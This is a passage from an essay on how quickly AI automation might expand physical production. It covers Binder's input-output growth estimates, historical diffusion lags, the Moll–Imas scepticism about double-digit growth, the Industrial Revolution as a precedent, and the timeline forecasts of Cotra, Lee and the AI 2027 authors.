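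Binder first estimates the delay with a simple formula. Suppose investors build a separate, fully automated sector alongside the existing economy. Let K be its capital, Y the output of the existing economy, and s the share of that output that investors put into the new sector each year. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes, so

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is

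K = (s·Y/g) · (e^(g·t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one. If producing Y takes capital worth v years of output, this happens when K = v·Y. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·v/s)

If g = 0.6, v = 3 and s = 13 percent, which is roughly the share of American output that now goes into buildings and equipment, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. Total output quadruples after 6.3 years, when the new sector produces three times as much as the old one, and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.6 years, when the new sector produces seven times as much. The second doubling therefore takes 1.8 years and the third 1.4.

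The investment share has a limited effect on the first doubling time because it appears inside a logarithm. If investment is 130 times smaller, at 0.1 percent of output, the first doubling takes 12.5 years, which is less than three times as long. Low investment therefore delays the explosion by years instead of preventing it, as long as the new sector needs nothing from people.

In the second part of the series, Binder replaces this formula with a model of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which industries should expand at each moment, without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because these industries start small. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and new power plants take a lot of capital. Every other industry needs electricity, so Binder uses it as the best single measure of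 the size of the economy.

| Assumptions | Electricity doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run as now, no construction lag | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Factories run round the clock, no construction lag | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round the clock, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Round the clock, one-year lag, 30 percent of output saved | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

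For the combinations he finds most plausible, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. The second takes about half as long, because by then most of the economy consists of industries that make capital goods.

Tearing down unneeded buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most. Most of these buildings are still in use, and a house contains little that is useful in a factory. Saving more than about 70 percent of output would not help, because the machinery and construction industries could not absorb the extra money.

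The planner knows the future and never builds the wrong plant. Real investors would have to guess which industries would run short, and some would guess wrong or wait to see what others did. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money, and that early automated construction may be slow while builders learn. He adds that the economy will probably have shifted towards robots and capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. Spending on data centres and power supply is an example of such a shift, although data centres are of limited use for producing materials such as steel.

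### New methods and old ones

American factories use methods that make sense when labour is expensive and interest rates are low. Those methods would be wasteful in an economy where robots are cheap and capital doubles every year. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster production could grow with other methods that exist or have existed.

The most certain saving comes from removing what factories need only because people work there, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. A second comes from running average plants more like the best ones. Binder also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a 30-year machine would spend most of its life in an economy that had outgrown it many times over. Finally, factories could use more robot labour and fewer specialised machines.

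Binder then searches old American input-output tables for methods that used less capital. The country's Von Neumann rate has fallen by more than half over the past seven decades because industry replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per tonne of steel. That tradeoff would be worthwhile if the workers were cheap robots. For 97 industries with comparable products, he uses a computer to choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

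| Methods of production | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, with separate lags for each industry | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what only human workers need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Best methods since 1947, with three of the changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table. For the most ambitious version of cheap, short-lived equipment, the estimates of how far each kind of machine could be simplified are guesses by Anthropic's model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of running out of fuel. If the switch to electricity slowed the second row's growth rate of 0.88 as much as it slowed his original economy, growth would be about 0.50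 to 0.56 and the doubling time 15 to 17 months. The safest of the improvements would therefore offset some of the slowdown from losing cheap oil, and a doubling time of a year or a little more would remain reasonable.

Delays also limit what better methods can achieve. In the simplest case, capital produces new capital at rate a, but each addition takes T years to start working. The growth rate then has to satisfy

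g = a · e^(−g·T)

With factory productivity a = 1 and a construction delay of half a year, the growth rate g is 0.70. Doubling a to 2 raises g to 1.13, an increase of about 60 percent. With a delay of two years, the same doubling raises g from 0.43 to only 0.60. An economy gains more from quicker construction, and less from more productive factories, the faster it grows.

### Other estimates, from a year to a month

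Davidson and Hadshar had already put the first doubling at about a year, in two separate estimates. Their figure is a starting speed, after which growth accelerates as robots get cheaper, while Binder's is the speed the economy would eventually settle at if technology stopped improving. Someone who accepts both could expect a slow build-up over several years, a doubling time of about a year once most production is automated, and shorter doubling times after that.

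The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because once labour is free, the doubling time depends mainly on how much an economy produces with a given amount of equipment. National totals give a similar figure without any tables. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion in 2017 with Binder's $34 trillion of capital, a ratio of 0.57 before allowing for the replacement of worn-out capital. The detailed tables add a check that no ordinary industry, such as steel or cement, needs so much capital that it would substantially change the result.

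The economist Robin Hanson made the basic argument much earlier, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers grows far more slowly, so today's growth has to come mainly from innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

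Hanson's estimate of a month is less than a tenth of Binder's estimate of a year, probably in part because they draw different boundaries around what has to double. In the two-industry example, a machine factory that got its materials for free could double its own stock in about eight months. If it also has to expand the industry that supplies it, doubling takes over 14 months. In a real economy, the factory would also have to expand mines, power plants and roads, which need a lot of capital relative to their output. Hanson gives no data for his estimates of weeks and months. Even Binder's most optimistic combination of existing methods takes more than four months, so a monthly doubling would need better technology than any that factories have used so far.

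Hanson also expected the two explosions to come in the opposite order. He reasoned that machines could not start an intelligence explosion until they were at least as smart as people, and that by then they could already replace factory workers. So far, AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic while robots still fail at most unfamiliar tasks. If research continues to be automated ahead of physical work, automated research could arrive years before the full automation from which Binder starts counting.

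Binder's growth rates depend mainly on manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so his starting point does not require robots that can replace babysitters or lawyers. But he assumes that machines can do all the work in those industries from the first day, and the input-output tables do not show how long automating that work will take.

### Chips and other shortages that averages hide

An industry in an input-output table is an average of many products, so the table can fail to show a shortage of one product whose output is hard to expand. Leading-edge chips are the most plausible example. Readers of Binder's first post argued that chip production might hold back the rest of the economy because it is extremely complex and has long delays.

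Replying as djbinder on GreaterWrong, he distinguished how fast an economy could grow if it already had the right mix of industries from how fast it could grow starting with what exists now. He saw no reason for chips to be the bottleneck in the first case, because they account for a small part of the capital and an economy can make up for long delays by building more chip factories earlier. He also doubted that chips would be the bottleneck in the second case, but said that he had not investigated it in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

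The way he built the tables makes this a real possibility. He tracks 398 industries, but data on their capital needs exist for only about 70 broader groups. He therefore gives chip factories the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of the electronics industry, including plants that assemble much simpler products. The model of the transition, where a shortage would matter most, combines all electronics into a single industry. The third part of the series adds a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips and a delay for starting up new fabs, but only for an economy that already has the right mix.

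Long construction delays are easier to handle in an economy that is already growing steadily than in one just starting to grow fast. If chip production has to double every year and a fab takes three years to reach full output, the industry must always have about seven times its present capacity under construction. An economy already growing at that pace could do this, but today's chip industry could not start building that much at once because ASML could not supply enough lithography machines. The tables also treat the United States as self-contained, although it imports those machines from the Netherlands and many of its chips from Taiwan.

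A shortage of the newest chips would not necessarily stop the robots. Older factories make the simpler chips for motors and sensors, and if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, about ten million of today's AI chips could replace the American workforce. On that estimate, Binder's scepticism looks justified for the first doubling or two. But if AI needs a hundred times as much computing to replace each worker, chips would be among the first things to run out.

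Power equipment has a similar problem. Binder counts three months for a large transformer, the time a factory takes to make one, and leaves out the waiting list, which may now add years. This makes sense for steady growth, since a waiting list means that factories are too small, and a growing economy would enlarge them. But the waiting list would still exist in the first years of the transition. The eventual growth rate is therefore the most reliable result of the series, and the estimate of four to five years before the first doubling could easily be too short.

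### Demand, and whether anyone would do it

Factories expand only if someone wants what they will eventually make. According to Binder, bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so demand could sustain expansion for most of the first decade after full automation.

It is less certain whether people could pay. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines at first make workers more productive and wages rise, but later machines take over most jobs and wages can fall. If most income then goes to the owners of machines, demand for ordinary goods depends on what those owners buy and what governments redistribute. Owners may prefer to keep investing, and governments may want weapons, so the machines could multiply for a long time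 without most people getting much of the output.

The transition still requires people to limit their consumption at the start. If consumption stays at its present level in Binder's transition, investment's share of output passes 60 percent after two years and approaches 90 percent after four. He doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long. If consumption can grow after the first year, the transition takes somewhat longer. Electricity still doubles within about six years even when people consume 80 percent of output, provided that factories run round the clock and new ones start working immediately.

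The forum writer Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that the analysis is very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair description of an input-output calculation, which gives the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows.

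Binder bases his argument about likelihood on politics rather than production data. He expects that someone would eventually automate industry, because a country that banned it would fall behind one that allowed it, and the temptation would never go away. This makes a permanent worldwide ban seem unlikely, but it is a much weaker guide to timing, because even a few years of hesitation by the main industrial countries would last as long as the first doubling.

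Binder's work changes what a sceptic of fast growth has to argue. Economists who predict a few extra percentage points of growth often seem to rely on a general sense that physical things take time. Binder uses the accounts to estimate that time, and with free labour he gets a year or two per doubling after a slow start. He concludes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and accepts that this may be right. Growth could also be slow if a country automated its industry but chose to consume nearly everything it made.

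## Past technologies and the pace of adoption

Even if machines could do all industrial work, as Binder assumes, companies would still have to buy them, redesign their factories, obtain permits and settle who pays when a robot hurts someone. Economists call the spread of a working technology "diffusion", and some critics think it will delay automation more than physical limits will.

### How long earlier machines took

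| Technology | First use | Majority use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | Early 1880s | More than half of factory power by about 1920 | Nearly 40 |
| Tractors on American farms | 1892 | About half of farms in 1950 | Nearly 60 |
| Shipping containers | 1956 | Most countries had a container port by the early 1980s | About 25 |
| Industrial robots | 1961 | Not reached (about 2 percent of American firms in 2018) | More than 55 so far |
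| Generative AI | 2022 | About 55 percent of American adults under 65 in August 2025 | Under 3 |

The economic historian Paul David explained the slow spread of electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam engine drove a whole factory through one long shaft and many belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Adoption was slow because few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked.

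Old factories would delay adoption less in a fast-growing economy, because builders can design new factories for robots from the start. Once industrial capacity has doubled, at least half of it is new, and after three doublings at least seven eighths of it is new. Old factories would therefore mostly slow the first doubling, which is already the slowest part of Binder's timetable.

The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that tractors also spread slowly because early models were poor and farm labour was cheap, so farmers were mostly right to wait. Firms have likewise been mostly right to wait for industrial robots, most of which still repeat one programmed movement. A lag counted from first use therefore includes the years engineers spent making the machine good enough, which belong to the capability interval. If Binder's starting condition held, that work would already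 be done. Measuring adoption by the share of firms that use robots also makes robots look rarer than they are, because most firms are small and many are offices or shops.

Generative AI spread so fast partly because people already owned the phones and computers it runs on. People who have tried it may also use it very little. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose surveys are the source of the figure in the table, found that American workers used it for only about 6 percent of their working hours in August 2025. A robot that moves boxes has to be manufactured, delivered and fitted into a workplace, so containers and tractors are probably better precedents for physical work than chatbots.

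### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Methods can improve very fast while adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

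The argument for slow adoption is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals learn from such failures to demand more evidence, which takes time to gather. Warehouses can accept less evidence because a mistake such as dropping a box does less harm.

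*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Technologik, takes a similar view of deployment and lists court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems among the obstacles. AI might get around some of them by finding new ways to make things, as Indian drug makers did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper manufacturing processes. But that also took years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change.

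Binder disagrees with the comparison to earlier machines and expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A new employee can read the manual, ask colleagues how things are done and work around an awkward old system, so the employer doesn't need to redesign the business first. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue instead that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy.

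The pace of adoption depends heavily on how capable the AI is. An AI that could do everything a skilled recruit does could also do much of the work of adoption, including writing the safety case and redesigning the factory. It could even run a new company that competes with those reluctant to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe systems that people have to supervise and fit into existing work, which fairly describes today's robots. It is less clear that their historical evidence applies to systems that need no such help, though even these would still need someone else to grant permits.

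The effect of AI on productivity is still hard to find. Luck notes in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But total factor productivity grew only 0.07 percent after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted for how hard existing staff and equipment were worked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and in July found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

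Computers had a similar start. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's remark in the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then sped up in the mid-1990s for about a decade. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI's gains to stay out of the data until companies stop using it to cut costs and start building new things with it. The weak figures so far give little indication of whether AI's effect will be long delayed or small, since either would produce weak figures in 2026.

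### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can turn this into an economic explosion, but they argue that such an explosion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline, and stress that the uncertainty is enormous. Moll has also bet money on a related claim, as described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

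Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison is useful, but it shows only that double-digit growth would be extraordinary. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Those countries could copy existing methods, and Binder's calculation requires nothing more than that.

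Moll and Imas then list five assumptions, all of which must hold.

The historical lags are evidence against the view that automation will be fast and cover the whole economy, and so is the difference between automating a task and automating a job. An interview in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach* gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted they would soon be out of work. Computers now read scans very well, but radiologists' pay and numbers are at record highs. Reading scans is one part of a "messy job", a bundle of mental and personal tasks that are hard to separate. Radiology is a poor guide to quarries and steel mills, however, because few of their customers care who did the work.

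Growth in machine-made products adds much to the economy only if people keep spending heavily on them. If a product becomes nearly free and people don't want much more of it, producing more adds little. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes that software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Making it free would release roughly a year's worth of normal growth, plus whatever people gained from using more of it. Spending would shift to land, scarce materials, messy jobs and what Moll and Imas call relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them.

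**Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation leads to growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Households that live hand to mouth suffer large losses in the model. Binder's model also needs a high rate of saving, though its economy still doubles every 20 months if it reinvests only half its output. Consumers need not be the buyers at first. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes AI systems paying one another to mine copper and build data centres, in a chain that starts with a person's request but involves few purchases by people.

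Automated factories would be attractive targets for AI-driven cyberattacks and would have no workers to fall back on. But a single attack would lower output without permanently slowing its growth. To keep an economy's annual growth at 10 percent instead of 50 percent, attackers would have to destroy more than a quarter of its output every year. Fear of attacks could do more damage than the attacks themselves if it made companies unwilling to let AI control their machines.

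A sceptic can rely least on the assumption that AI automates research and technology improves explosively. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on new research, so automated research matters to him only because it might bring the necessary AI and robots sooner.

Listing the conditions for any outcome makes it look improbable. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. They are not independent, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy would also give firms a strong reason to invest. The first three still matter a lot, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will hold within 15 years.

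### Where the two sides measure different things

Moll and Imas measure gross domestic product (GDP), while Binder measures physical output. GDP growth is the average growth in output across products, weighted by spending on each. When a product's price falls faster than the quantity people buy rises, its weight shrinks.

In a hypothetical economy, people spend 20 percent of their money on physical goods and 80 percent on services. Each year, the output of goods doubles and their price falls by 70 percent, while the output of services grows by 2 percent and their price stays constant.

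| Year | Output of goods at the end of the year | Goods' share of spending at the start of the year | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 4 times | 13% | 15% |
| 3 | 8 times | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 16 times | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 times | 3% | 5% |

By the fifth year, Binder would report an explosion well under way, while Moll and Imas would report growth at about the top of their baseline range. The second column is the better guide to weapons, pollution or how many robots exist. GDP is probably a better guide to how much better off people feel, though Moll and Imas add that it may miss some of the benefits of AI.

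Measurement explains only part of the dispute. Binder expects investors to compete for machines and building materials in the first years of the transition, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Most spending would go to investment, and the boom would show up fully in GDP. If Binder is right about those years, double-digit GDP growth would be hard to avoid.

The two sides also count from different starting points. Moll and Imas count 10 to 15 years from 2026. Binder counts from the arrival of AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which he thinks could happen in 2030 or 2050. If that AI arrived in 2036, diffusion took three years and the first doubling took another four to five, output would double by 2043 or 2044, just after Moll and Imas's period ends.

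Binder says that diffusion can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when the AI will arrive. That is true when predicting a calendar date, but not when estimating how long physical production would lag behind automated research. That lag depends less on when the AI arrives, so diffusion may be one of the largest remaining factors. The lags in the table also lasted decades rather than a few years.

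The remaining disagreement is about facts: whether firms will take on AI as they would a worker or as they would an unfamiliar machine, how soon it will be able to do physical jobs, and how much of the new output its owners will reinvest.

### What the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for

People who expect explosive growth often point out that growth has already sped up greatly once. According to *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026), British output per person grew about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. This precedent might make a tenfold acceleration today seem possible.

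Clancy thinks it is misleading to compare a tenfold rise in growth today with the one during the Industrial Revolution. When average growth is 0.07 percent, ten times the average is only 0.7 percent, and single years with growth that high were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Years in which the world economy grows at ten times its average rate are much rarer today. The Industrial Revolution made growth that had previously occurred in good years normal, whereas growth of 20 percent would be outside nearly all modern experience.

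Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a year's growth from the average. Growth rose by 0.95 percentage points. If the standard deviation was 4 points (an invented figure), that rise was about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a modern economy with a standard deviation of 2 points, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation would add only about half a point. Using real data, Clancy calculates growth of about 2.8 percent a year in the most advanced economies, which is faster than now but far less than ten times as fast.

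The factor of 15 is fragile. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870, which is less than a fourfold increase. The ratio is very sensitive to the choice of dates because the earlier growth rate is close to zero. The acceleration itself is not in doubt, even though records from before 1800 are poor. Benjamin Jones, in a review of a 2021 report by Davidson, argues that growth must have accelerated because people need a minimum income to survive. If incomes had grown 1 percent a year for the 500 years before 1800, people in 1300 would have lived on less than a hundredth of the income of 1800, and would have starved.

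But 2.8 percent is not much of a forecast either. Medieval growth varied so much largely because of harvests, plagues and wars, which do not limit what robots can do to a modern economy. Clancy's measure shows how unusual an acceleration would look in the data. It is a good answer to anyone who simply multiplies today's growth by ten or fifteen, but it does not address an argument about what causes growth to speed up.

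Coal made the British economy less dependent on land. Before the nineteenth century, land supplied nearly everything, including food, wood for fuel, and fodder for the horses that did much of the heavy work. If the amount of land is fixed and land has a weight of 0.3 in production, with capital and labour sharing the rest, doubling the number of people and the amount of capital raises output by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, so output per person falls by 19 percent. If the weight of land drops to 0.05, the same doubling raises output by a factor of 1.93, and output per person falls by only 3 percent.

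Steam engines made that drop possible, because a coal mine takes up very little land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with firewood would have required a forest about one and a half times the size of the two countries. In a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that the falling importance of land explains much of the faster growth during the Industrial Revolution. Rents stayed nearly flat between 1750 and 1800 even though the population rose by about 45 percent, which should have raised rents sharply in an economy that still depended on land.

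Labour is the scarce input today, so machines that replace it could transform the economy, as the steam engine transformed Britain's. On this reading, the important question is how much human labour AI and its supply chain still need. Labour's share of national income has not fallen much in the 2020s, so the substitution has hardly begun. The steam engine also supports the people who expect delay, because Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Britain's growth did not take off until around 1800.

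### Permits, accidents and unions

Driverless taxis show how regulators, accidents and competition between governments affect a machine that works in public. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations within days, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Binder predicts the same for robots if one US state regulates them out, with the build-out moving to a neighbouring state.

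In March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the same governor suspended the company's tests. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

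Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same rules. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the cars took about eleven years to get working. Paid round-the-clock service in San Francisco followed less than three years later, and Waymo spent part of that time on the technology too. Regulation ended two careless programmes but delayed Waymo's careful one by a few years at most. Robots inside a fenced factory should face fewer obstacles than taxis, because the people they could injure are employees, whom existing safety law already covers.

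Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly because permits can take longer than construction. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and did not have all their approvals until 2023. They planned to build the line in about three years. An economy that needs to double its electricity supply in four years cannot wait fifteen years for permits, so it would have to change the rules or put factories next to their own power plants.

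Governments can change such rules. In Works in Progress' *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs*, Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood argue that many groups in England could block new projects until the revolution of 1688 removed their vetoes and let growth begin. But Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson find that English productivity started to rise around 1600, so removing the vetoes may have helped growth that was already under way.

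Workers can resist too, and they have often settled for a share of the gains. In 1960, dockworkers' leaders on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for a fund that protected their incomes and paid for early retirement. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts were still fighting automation in October 2024, when they closed their ports for three days. Both groups had power because ships had to use their ports. Workers at an existing car plant have some of the same power, but a new robot factory built elsewhere has no existing workforce to resist automation.

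Binder expects restraint to fail mainly because countries compete with each other. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Even if the United States and China agreed to hold back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. Uber's truck to Arizona is a small example of the same pressure, which took effect within days.

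Rivalry between countries has worked more slowly. Factories and steam engines gave Britain an obvious industrial and military advantage, yet its continental rivals took decades to catch up, partly because they lacked skilled workers, cheap coal and capital. Hesitating would set a country back far more under annual doubling than it did when growth was 1 percent a year. But a country falls behind only after another has started, and during the slow first years a cautious government could look at its neighbour's half-built factories and see little reason to hurry.

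## Forecasts, scenarios and bets compared

Few people have directly forecast the delay between automated research and physical production. Most forecasters predict when a single event will happen, counting from the day they write, so a reader has to subtract one predicted date from another to get the delay.

### Cotra's dates and Lee's

In April 2026, Cotra expected research adequacy, when AI systems could make at least some progress without researchers, within a couple of years. In Planned Obsolescence, she allowed another couple of years until research parity and up to one more until research supremacy. Taken literally, these estimates give dates of about 2028, 2030 and 2031. She thinks the production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate.

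Cotra's forecasts of self-sufficient AI give a rough date for production adequacy, because AI systems that can survive without people need a supply chain that runs without people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considered such systems plausible within five to ten years (2031 to 2036), and in her debate with Lee she called them more likely than not within ten. On these dates, production adequacy would come three to eight years after research adequacy, one to six years after research parity, and at most about five years after research supremacy.

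These gaps are less reliable than the dates behind them. Cotra expects companies to automate digital and physical work in parallel, so physical work need not wait for research to finish. She also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her research dates predate METR's report on Anthropic. If she made them two years earlier in response to that report but kept her date for self-sufficient AI, the gap would grow by two years even though nothing about robots had changed.

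Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent. He also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Together, his estimates put the prototype roughly 30 to 40 years away.

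His estimate for mass production is also moderately cautious. Going from this year's output of about 54,000 humanoids to a stock of 100 million takes about ten doublings of yearly production. If that took 10 to 20 years, production would double every one to two years, compared with every six months recently. He and Cotra disagree more about when a robot worth mass-producing will exist.

Cotra and Lee both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids built. She also wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and count the people it still needs. She guesses there are tens of millions. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments are rising fast, but they are weak evidence while so few of the robots do ordinary work.

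### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast forecast, is a story in which AI companies automate AI research, reach superintelligence soon afterwards, and then build a robot economy. The transformation to a robot economy takes about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that his team started from how fast economies changed during the Second World War and guessed that superintelligent managers could transform an economy five times faster.

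The factor of five comes from differences between people. Kokotajlo argues that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary managers, which suggests that people are far from the limit on speed. By his reasoning, if Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. The argument is reasonable support for the possibility of improvement, but it gives little evidence of the size, because a manager's skill does not make a grinding machine arrive sooner.

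If five years of growth at the wartime pace of American fighter production were compressed into one, annual output of humanoid robots would rise about 170-fold, from 54,000 to about 9 million. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible after three years with ordinary people, not a superintelligence, in charge. For robots alone, the scenario is therefore about three times as fast as their careful estimate.

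The wartime economy as a whole grew much more slowly than fighter production. American output rose by about 18 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, a rate that would multiply it by about 2.3 in five years. Some of this growth came from using people and factories that the Depression had left idle, a source that would not be available again.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new tools. Kokotajlo replied that these would slow things down "enormously", which is why the transformation takes a whole year. He thinks the wartime examples already include such obstacles. But governments at war removed many of them, so the comparison holds only if governments treat building robots as urgently as they treated building bombers. He expects rivalry with China to create that urgency.

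Kokotajlo thinks growth could be far faster once robots do most of the work. He suggests an upper bound of a doubling every few weeks, as with grass, or even every few hours, as with algae, though neither of these, like flies and rats, has to make chips to reproduce.

The title has caused some confusion. A note that the team added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while its median estimates were somewhat later. The dates have since moved in both directions:

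- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's model had in April. Better modelling accounted for more of the change than new evidence did.
- Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates slightly.
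- In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

All of these dates are for digital work. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The team's other scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes such a slowdown. It sets out what they think governments should do, and they say explicitly that it is not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This ten-year political delay would be longer than many estimates of the physical delay. It would also give robot makers more time, so physical production might follow superintelligence more quickly in 2040 than it would have in 2030.

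In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario, household robots become as reliable and as widely adopted in 2028–2030 as Waymo's taxis were in 2025. Robots then take on several basic physical jobs in 2030–2032. Robots and software improve together in this scenario, so there is no sharp moment from which to measure a delay.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. This forecast is about expertise, so it could come true when AI knows how to run a steel mill, for example, but no one has built the robots to work in one.

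Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns readers to distinguish the time until an AI has some capability from the time until it has some physical effect. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

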